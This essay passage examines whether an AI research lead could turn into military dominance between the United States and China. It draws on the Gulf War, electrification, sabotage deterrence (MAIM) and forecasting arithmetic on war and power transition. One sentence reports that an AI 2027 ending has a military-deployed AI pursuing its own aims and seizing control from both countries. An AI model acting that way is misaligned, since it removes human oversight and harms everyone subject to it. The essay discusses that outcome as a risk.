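Weapons are also a poor guide to how far such a change has gone. A state with the world's most productive economy can lose a battle because its missiles are worse, and a state can keep the best weapons for years after a rival has overtaken its economy. Britain still had the world's largest navy in 1914, when American productivity was already higher.

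## Forecasts of the AI competition that draw on military history

Several well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence assume that a lead in technology will quickly become a lead in military power. They hold that the first country to build *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could soon have weapons no rival can match. The argument has four steps:

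1. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of months grows.
2. The leader turns its better AI into weapons in the field.
3. The rival cannot deter, copy or sabotage the project in time.
4. The leader uses its advantage, or the rival gives way.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect AI to decide which great power leads, perhaps without a war.

### Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027, and superintelligence to follow roughly a year later.

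Aschenbrenner took the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter just as much, because AI would compress decades of research into that time. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes an interview in which he said the stakes included "what the world order for the next century will be".

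The Gulf War supports only part of his argument. Biddle's simulations suggest that the coalition's technology was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes. The coalition had also spent years buying equipment and training crews before the war, and a laboratory that pulls ahead has done neither. The war shows what a large lead in deployed military technology can do, but not how to turn a research lead into one.

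### How a lead of months could grow

Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and AI starts to make the leader's research go ten times as fast. Six months later, when the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap in technology is

*G* = *m* × *L*

where *L* is the lead on the calendar, *m* is the speed of research relative to the old pace, and *G* is the gap in years of progress at the old pace. To turn a two-year lead into the 20-year gap of the Gulf War, research would have to go ten times as fast. With a six-month lead, it would have to go forty times as fast.

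If the follower's research then speeds up just as much, the leader is still only six months ahead. Its technology is far better at any given moment, but the follower gets each new capability six months later, so the leader has to build and use something within that time.

Aschenbrenner compared the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did and a true hydrogen bomb three years after, so the American lead hardly changed. Neither bomb gave the United States lasting superiority.

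*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could speed up its own development. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. According to a forum summary, by mid-2027 OpenBrain's research goes ten times as fast as before, and China has stolen one of its models. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

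In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was initially about 65 per cent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. But their forecast dates were already moving earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

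The sharpest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

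The revision rests mainly on METR's estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.5. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed of 1.7 by November below 4 per cent. The model had underestimated the speed of progress, which is a reason to take fast progress seriously but also to distrust exact dates.

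A six-month lead at 1.7 times the old speed equals about ten months of ordinary progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. The argument holds only if progress keeps accelerating, as Lifland and colleagues expect it to once AI can replace human researchers.

The best objection to the idea that the lead will grow is that a rival could steal the leader's AI. Lifland and colleagues themselves think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Copying a file is much quicker than copying a fighter engine. A possible reply is that stolen AI soon goes out of date. If a thief needed two months to put a stolen model to use, and the leader's research went ten times as fast as before, the leader would by then have made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace. But the thief could then use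 the model to speed up its own research, as far as its supply of chips allowed.

### What electricity did to armed forces

Jeffrey Ding's theory of economic leadership emphasises the spread of technology, and he has applied a similar idea to armed forces. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and slowly. These technologies improve many kinds of equipment a little and also raise the output of civilian factories. Armed forces get the full benefit only after decades, and those backed by strong civilian industry gain most.

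Ding and Dafoe test the argument on electricity. Useful industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, and many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1911 a writer in an American magazine imagined waves of electricity destroying everything for hundreds of miles. Electricity's actual military uses were searchlights, telephones, radio and the central control of a ship's guns. Even Bradley Fiske, who did much to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, largely because captains feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea.

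Russia was a great power that fell behind in electricity. Its armed forces promoted the technology energetically and made good electric mines, but the country had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed marching orders that the Russians had failed to encrypt, and captured 100,000 men.

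Ding and Dafoe checked whether Russia was backward in general by looking at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. The Russian navy had 18 modern submarines, and the best of them equaled foreign designs. The comparison helps, but it does not rule out poverty as the main reason for Russia's weakness in electricity, because a poor country can build a few excellent submarines more easily than it can equip millions of soldiers with telephones.

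Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, counting from the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s. The date depends heavily on which use of electricity one chooses as the comparison. The table takes the intervals between their dates for radio at sea, one of the faster cases, and counts them forward from 2012.

| Stage | Radio at sea | Same interval after 2012 |
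|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1888 | 2012 |
| In service with the leading navy | 1900 | 2024 |
| First use in war | 1904 | 2028 |
| Widespread in that navy | 1914 | 2038 |

American forces had used AI to help choose targets in war by early 2026, so the first military uses of AI are arriving at least as fast as those of radio did. Ding and Dafoe include among their slow cases an electrically powered machine gun that American forces first used in Vietnam, which makes electrification look slower than it would have seemed to most soldiers. They also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. So the 2050s are better read as a late date for AI's broad effects than as the earliest one.

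### Whether AI can shorten the delay

AI differs from electricity in one way that matters here, because it can do some of the engineering needed to put it to use. How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. If a share *f* of a delay of *T* years is research and engineering, and AI does that part *s* times as fast, the new delay is

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose the old delay was 40 years and AI does research and engineering ten times as fast as people. The new delay would be 22 years if research and engineering took up half of the old one, and less than eight years if they took up nine-tenths. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work, which is building factories, testing weapons, training troops and persuading commanders to change how they fight.

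The history of electricity suggests which delays would remain. AI could have done the work of many of the engineers Russia lacked, but it could not have replaced the transformers the country also lacked. Better engineering would not have persuaded American captains to accept orders by radio either. That took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders.

One reply is that modern weapons depend increasingly on software, which an army can change overnight. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), calls the speed of adaptation the new form of military superiority. This argument fits the drone war in Ukraine, but both armies learned quickly there, so each advantage was brief. Rapid adaptation helps a leader field an improvement sooner, but it can also help a rival respond sooner.

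A different reply draws on wartime manufacturing. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) describes how the scenario uses American bomber production in the Second World War as a precedent for building robots very quickly. Production has risen rapidly in wartime. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. The United States built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War.

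American industry could do this because it was already the largest in the world and could convert car factories. China now has the larger manufacturing industry. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American ones about 34,000. The bomber analogy therefore suggests that the country with the factories to build a new design can make the best use of it, even if another country invented it.

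Freymann and Halem (2025) similarly argue that, in the competition between the United States and China, the country that invents less can catch up by getting new equipment to its troops sooner. They also expect new technologies to work alongside older ships and aircraft for a long time, often making them more effective. AI that does engineering will probably shorten the delays that Ding and Dafoe describe, first in software and cyberattacks and later in weapons that need new factories.

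### Sabotage as a deterrent

The argument also depends on the rival doing nothing while the leader pulls away. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. The three think that fear of such sabotage should deter any state from making the attempt.

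Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a rival disrupting an AI project before it succeeds. The rival has to judge how close the project is to success, and it may get this wrong.

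*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising way to restrain the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work). But it warns that sabotage could lead to war and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It adds that if companies learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

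Nuclear history supports the point about delay. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In AI, however, a delay might be enough, because if the leader is only six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months removes the lead.

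Forecasts can make sabotage more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create the danger it describes. If Chinese leaders believed that an American lead would soon be permanent, they would have a reason to attack while they still could, as Sparta did against Athens. This criticism weakens Aschenbrenner's case for racing to build superintelligence, but it does not show that he was wrong about what superintelligence could do.

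### Using the advantage

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In those years the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first and were unwilling to start another great war, so their monopoly gave them much less influence than a forecaster might have expected.

Both countries now have nuclear weapons, so exploiting even a large conventional advantage would be extremely dangerous. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence might find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. That would remove the objection only if the attack worked almost perfectly the first time. Destroying 99 per cent of the roughly 600 warheads the Pentagon estimated China had in 2024 would still leave about six.

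In the 2025 RAND Corporation paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd distinguish a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, from a wider shift in national power through the economy and society. They find few wonder weapons in history and think success has usually depended more on how well institutions adopted a technology.

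Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describes eight possible futures. The United States gains most in some and its adversaries gain most in others, and much depends on whether a few governments and companies control the technology or many do. The report doesn't give probabilities for these futures, so it can't be used to predict which to expect, but it does show that the argument that AI will lead to American or Chinese leadership leaves out several possibilities.

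One ending of *AI 2027* is a more extreme example. In it, the American government deploys OpenBrain's systems throughout its armed forces, partly because it fears losing to China. The AI has aims of its own and eventually takes control from both countries.

### The warning of 2019

Most AI forecasts start with the United States ahead, but *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) warned that the United States might one day fight China with inferior technology. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote it with Greg Grant for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank.

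During the Cold War, the United States offset larger Soviet forces with better technology, first small nuclear weapons and then precise conventional ones. Work and Grant argued that China was trying to offset American technology in three phases. It would first compete while behind, then roughly match the United States in guided weapons and the networks that direct them, and finally surpass it and push American forces back beyond Guam.

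They listed five ways in which China was pursuing this:

- acquiring American technology through industrial espionage and closer ties between civilian and military research
- learning to cripple the networks that connect American sensors and weapons
- building enough long-range missiles to strike effectively at the start of a war
- keeping some weapons secret until a war began
- becoming the world leader in AI and using it for military superiority

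They admitted that Chinese strategists did not describe their aims in these words, so the three phases are an American interpretation of what China was buying and writing. But China's military budget clearly rose, growing by at least 620 per cent after inflation between 1996 and 2015.

The economic part of the warning looks weaker now. Work and Grant noted in 2019 that China's output at market exchange rates was 63 per cent of America's in 2017 and on course to become the world's largest by 2030. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it was still about 63 per cent of America's in 2025, although China's economy is the larger of the two after adjusting for its lower prices.

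*The Great Military Rivalry* (Allison and Glick-Unterman, 2021) went further, declaring that American military primacy was over. It repeated Work's statement that the United States had lost the most realistic Pentagon war games over Taiwan by 18 to 0. Work was also behind the 2019 warning, so the two sources are not independent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, got different results from a war game it ran 24 times for a 2023 report. The United States and its partners stopped a Chinese invasion in most runs, but usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

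Even if the United States lost a real war near Taiwan, its technology would not necessarily be inferior. Allison and Glick-Unterman thought China could win before enough American forces arrived, so distance and the number of forces might decide the outcome. They also pointed out that the American defense budget pays for commitments on almost every continent, while China prepares mainly for war close to home.

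### Research leads and fielded leads in 2026

American companies have the strongest AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, at four to eight months. The gap is a rough guide to how far China is behind because the best open models are Chinese, but it leaves out any models either country has kept secret.

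The American lead in computing power seems larger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 per cent, although its data omitted many clusters. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since 2022, but has relaxed some of the limits. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best American-designed chips, so a war there could cut off much of the supply that the American lead depends on.

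China has the advantage in producing ships, missiles and small drones. A slide from US naval intelligence that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 230 times America's, though most of that capacity is in yards that build merchant ships. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China counted more than 370 ships and submarines in its navy. The US Navy had fewer than 300, though they were larger on average and included better submarines. The same report estimated that China had about 1,800 land-based ballistic missiles with ranges between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States, which a treaty with Moscow barred from having such missiles until 2019, still has far fewer.

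The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones, and Ukraine has shown how useful civilian suppliers can be to an army. The United States has used up many of its air-defence missiles in the war with Iran. But that war also gave American forces experience with AI, which Chinese forces lack. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can say little about how well its military AI would work in one.

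Freymann and Halem call technological superiority America's most important advantage, but they worry more that China might think it could win a long war by outproducing the United States. AI could increase either advantage. If an American model designed a much better missile and China obtained a similar model six months later, the country with more missile factories might gain more from the invention. The United States could then lose a war because it had too few missiles, even while it led in AI research, so the defeat would be poor evidence that China had overtaken it in AI.

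### Talks between the two governments

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

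The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast it develops AI or how many AI weapons it builds, so the talks have done little to slow the competition. The incident channel could still reduce the danger of a war over suspected sabotage, because a government whose large AI project failed without explanation could at least ask the other about it before striking back.

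## How to estimate whether a defeat would mark a transition

The forecast about defeated leaders is too vague to score as written. Two people could watch the same war and disagree about whether the loser had worse weapons, or whether its leadership had passed to anyone. A forecaster needs to turn it into a question that a stranger could answer yes or no years later.

### A question that someone could settle

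Forecasting websites routinely write such questions. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* was about whether the forces of Taiwan and China would have a deadly clash before 1 October 2026. Its rules covered how to treat groups that mixed soldiers with civilians, and excluded cyberattacks alone. In January 2026 the crowd put the chance at 16 per cent. A month earlier, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page showed a consensus of 1 per cent for China invading, blockading or attacking the main island of Taiwan within six months. The first question covered a slightly longer period, but wording probably explains most of the gap, since a fatal clash between coastguards would count only for the first.

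A question about leadership needs four definitions, which might look like this:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| War | American and Chinese forces fight each other directly, beginning before 2037, with at least 1,000 battle deaths |
| Defeat | A year after the fighting stops, China holds territory that the United States fought to keep from it |
| Technological inferiority | A panel chosen in advance judges that the United States would probably have avoided defeat if its weapons and supporting systems had been as good as China's, with the same numbers, crews and distances |
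| Transition | China leads the United States on the chosen measures in 2044, 2045 and 2046 |

The threshold of 1,000 deaths comes from the Correlates of War project, whose data many researchers use. Technological inferiority is the hardest term to judge, because the panel has to imagine a war that did not happen. Under this wording, a defeat caused by a shortage of good missiles would not count. The gap between the war and the final measurement allows time for a recovery; four years after the fall of Saigon, for example, it was still too early to score American decline.

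Whether a defeat would mark a transition can depend entirely on how power is measured. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In it, 58 per cent expected China to be the top economic power in 2036, but nearly three-quarters expected the United States to be the leading military power, and only 4 per cent expected China to be the dominant power overall. Most of these experts therefore forecast a transition by 2036 if the term means that China has the stronger economy, but hardly any do if it means that China is dominant.

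The answer also depends on the question's deadline. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council, commenting on the survey, calculate that China's economy would pass America's at market exchange rates in 2041 if 2025 growth rates continued. On that path, a question about whether China will overtake America would resolve as no with a 2040 deadline and yes with a 2046 deadline. China's output is now about 63 per cent of America's, so it would have to grow roughly 3 percentage points a year faster in dollar terms to catch up by 2041. If it grew only 2 points faster, it would catch up around 2048.

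### Two routes to a transition

Once the terms are fixed, a forecaster can split the probability of a transition into two parts:

*P*(*T*) = *P*(*D*) × *P*(*T* given *D*) + *P*(no *D*) × *P*(*T* given no *D*)

*T* is a transition and *D* is a defeat through inferior technology. The chance of *D* is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance of such a defeat if there is a war.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent, the chance of such a defeat in a war is 30 per cent, and the chance of a transition is 50 per cent after the defeat and 15 per cent otherwise. Out of 10,000 futures, 1,000 contain a war and 300 contain the defeat. A transition follows in 150 of those 300. Of the other 9,700 futures, 1,455 contain a transition. That makes 1,605 transitions, so the overall chance of a transition is about 16 per cent. Only about a tenth of the transitions come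 after the defeat.

But seeing the defeat would raise the estimate from 16 to 50 per cent. The defeat occurs in 9.3 per cent of the futures with a transition (150 of 1,605) and in 1.8 per cent of those without one (150 of 8,395). The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, about 5, which measures how strongly the defeat indicates a transition. In this example the defeat is strong evidence of a transition, but most transitions happen without it. If the defeat did not happen, the estimate would fall only from 16 to 15 per cent.

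The rise to 50 per cent can overstate the effect of the defeat, because a power that loses in this way may already have been in decline. Suppose the leaders in those 300 futures would have had a 40 per cent chance of losing their position even without the war. The defeat would then add only 10 percentage points. Someone who only wants to predict who will lead can use the 50 per cent figure, but a government deciding whether to fight needs to know how much of that risk the defeat would cause.

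The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of a transition | Share that follows the defeat | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 9% | 5.2 |
| War 5% | 15.5% | 5% | 5.4 |
| War 20% | 17.1% | 18% | 4.8 |
| Transition after the defeat 25% | 15.3% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Transition after the defeat 90% | 17.3% | 16% | 43 |
| Transition otherwise 5% | 6.4% | 24% | 15 |
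| Transition otherwise 30% | 30.6% | 5% | 2.3 |

The overall chance of a transition depends mostly on the last input, the chance of one without such a defeat. Even if the defeat made a transition certain, the overall chance would rise only to 17.6 per cent. For half of all transitions to follow the defeat, the chance of the defeat would have to be 23 per cent instead of 3, which is impossible if the chance of any war is only 10 per cent. A forecaster should therefore work hardest on the other routes to a transition, such as economic growth, alliances and how soon AI changes the economy. The chance of a transition after the defeat matters mainly for interpreting the defeat if it happens.

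A transition could also follow other kinds of war. In 700 of the 10,000 futures, the two countries fight but the United States does not lose because of inferior technology. It may lose because it has too few ships, or win with ruinous losses. If leadership passed in 30 per cent of these futures, there would be 210 transitions, more than the 150 that follow a defeat caused by inferior technology.

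### What twelve wars in sixteen rivalries can show

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries gives an obvious base rate of 75 per cent for the chance of war. Even if the cases were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 48 to 93 per cent. But they are not independent. Germany, for example, is the rising power in three of the twelve wars, and the second of these helped cause the third. If the sixteen cases held only as much information as eight independent ones, six of them wars, the interval would widen to between 35 and 97 per cent.

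Allison's count also gives the chance of war over a whole rivalry, not over ten years. For a fifty-year rivalry with constant risk, a 75 per cent chance of war works out to about 24 per cent per decade. Nobody knows how long the present rivalry will last, and all but the last few of his cases predate nuclear weapons.

The base rate for the next step is even weaker, because a regional leader clearly lost due to worse weapons in only two of the earlier cases. One of those two leaders then lost its leadership. That gives an interval from about 1 to 99 per cent, so the 50 per cent in the example is little more than a guess.

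### Whether major war has become rarer

No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War, so older wars may overstate the danger. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) tests this with 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. It defines large wars as the top quarter by battle deaths, those with at least 26,625. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years from 1940 on.

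Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, so luck could explain the "long peace". The peace would have to last about another century before the data could rule out luck.

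Luck matters so much because a few wars are far larger than the rest. Clauset estimates that the sizes of wars above about 7,000 deaths follow a *power law*. By his estimate, raising the death threshold tenfold reduces the number of wars above it by a factor of only about 3.4. If the frequency and sizes of wars still follow the historical pattern, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century, or roughly 6 per cent per decade.

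These results do not show that the danger is constant because, as Clauset concedes, there are too few large wars for a powerful test. The rate after 1940 was half the earlier rate, but even if that decline is real, his method could not confirm it until around 2100.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found little sign of a decline. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he divided the number of conflicts by the number of opportunities for conflict because the number of states has grown. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half.

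Braumoeller found no such fall in how deadly wars are. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, in a century with fifty wars, there is a 13 per cent chance that at least one kills more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle. That is about 0.3 per cent for each war.

Braumoeller was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had reached a very different result. In a passage quoted in *I'm interviewing Bear Braumoeller about Only the Dead*, Pinker used the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 to calculate that a 65-year stretch with only one such war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Braumoeller counted about two *systemic* wars a century (wars that engulf the whole system) and thought it would take 150 years without one to establish a trend.

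Much of the disagreement between Pinker and Braumoeller comes from the kinds of war they counted. If wars occur at random at a steady rate, Pinker's result implies one between great powers about every seven years, so decades without one would be very surprising. At Braumoeller's rate of 2 per cent a year, the 81 years since 1945 would pass without a systemic war about 19 per cent of the time. Both can be right, since wars between great powers have probably become rarer but nobody can yet tell whether the very largest wars have. A limited clash between the United States and China would be closer to the kind of war Pinker counted.

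Braumoeller thought that *international orders*, groups of states that accept common rules, predicted conflict better than the passage of time. Such orders tend to keep peace among their members but make war with other orders more likely. If he was right, a worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk of conflict between any two rivals.

### Current forecasts of a war between the United States and China

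On the forecasting website Metaculus, 575 forecasters answering *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) put the chance at 15 per cent in mid-November 2025, up from 9 per cent about a year earlier. A separate group of 60 also put the chance of a war before 2050 at 15 per cent. Both figures can be right only if there is no chance of a first war between 2035 and 2050, so at least one group was probably careless. All these figures predate the war with Iran and the summits of autumn 2026.

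The experts whom Aylward and colleagues surveyed sound more alarmed. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and more than 40 per cent expected a world war. But these figures are the share of experts who expected each event, not the probability that it will happen. If every expert put the chance of an attack at 55 per cent, all of them might say they expected one. An attack on Taiwan would also not count as a war with the United States if the Americans stayed out.

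American officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Chinese leaders want to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think the danger may rise afterwards if the party that champions a separate Taiwanese identity wins again.

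The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, expects intense but managed rivalry until 2035 and a lower risk of direct war. An earlier set of his predictions scored 82.3 per cent for accuracy, but he did the scoring himself, and a high score means little if many of the predictions were easy.

Given these forecasts and the long record, a reasonable estimate of the chance of war over the next decade is about 10 or 15 per cent. The exact figure has little effect on the chance of a transition. In the invented example, raising the chance of war from 9 to 15 per cent increases the total chance of a transition from 15.9 to 16.6 per cent.

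Forecasters could also test directly whether a defeat would be evidence of a transition. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked in *US-China war before 2035?* for the chance of war if the United States said it would defend Taiwan with nuclear weapons, and the chance if it did not say so. The 22 forecasters gave about 5 per cent in both cases, so they did not treat such a statement as evidence about war. A similar pair of questions about defeat and transition would supply two of the example's four inputs.

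### What happened to the winners

Inferring a transition from a defeat assumes that the winner can keep what it wins, which past winners have not always done. The RAND Corporation examined ten past great-power wars, from the Crimean War to the Korean War, to study what might follow a future one. Alexandra Evans (2023) recounts the history of these wars in the second volume of *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War*. In the first volume, Priebe, Frederick and colleagues (2023) draw lessons from that history and imagine four future wars.

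Several of the victories had drawbacks for the winner. Russia beat the Ottomans in 1878, but a congress of the European powers then cut back its gains. Priebe and colleagues argue that the war sped up Russia's decline by draining its resources and unsettling the Balkans. Japan had trouble keeping its gains after 1895 and 1905. But Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 made it the leading power in central Europe, as its planners had expected.

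Before each of the ten wars, at least some leaders or planners misjudged something important, such as how long the war would last, who would join in or what would follow. Declining powers seemed especially slow to notice that a new technology was helping a rising rival. This is a reason to distrust a leading power's estimate of its own chance of losing.

The four imagined wars last from three to eight months and stop short of a large-scale nuclear exchange.

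| Imagined war | What follows |
|---|---|
| China takes Taiwan | The United States leads a new alliance in Asia; Japan and South Korea seek nuclear weapons |
| The United States and Japan defeat China in the East China Sea | China rearms and forms an alliance with Russia |
| A war over Taiwan ends without a clear winner | An arms race begins, and China attacks again four years later |
| A war with Russia ends without a clear winner | Germany closes its bases to American forces; Poland seeks nuclear weapons |

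In the first case, the United States loses the war but gains allies, because China's neighbours stop hedging and turn to the United States for protection. Priebe and colleagues could not imagine a plausible war of this kind in which the United States beat China or Russia so badly that the loser stopped being a great power. They expected "evolution" rather than "revolution" in the international order. Even the winner would be weaker relative to countries that had stayed out of the war.

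Priebe and colleagues chose the winners in advance, so their scenarios cannot show which outcomes are likely. They also expected states to unite against a threatening winner, so the new alliance in the first scenario partly reflects that expectation. They warned that American alliances might prove fragile in a war and that the United States might choose a smaller role after one. It could then give up its leadership while remaining a great power.

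Still, the study is a reason to put the chance of a transition after a defeat below 50 per cent. A 30 per cent chance would barely change the total in the invented example, from 16.1 to 15.5 per cent, but it would lower the likelihood ratio from about 5 to 2.3, making the defeat less than half as strong a sign that leadership was passing to China.
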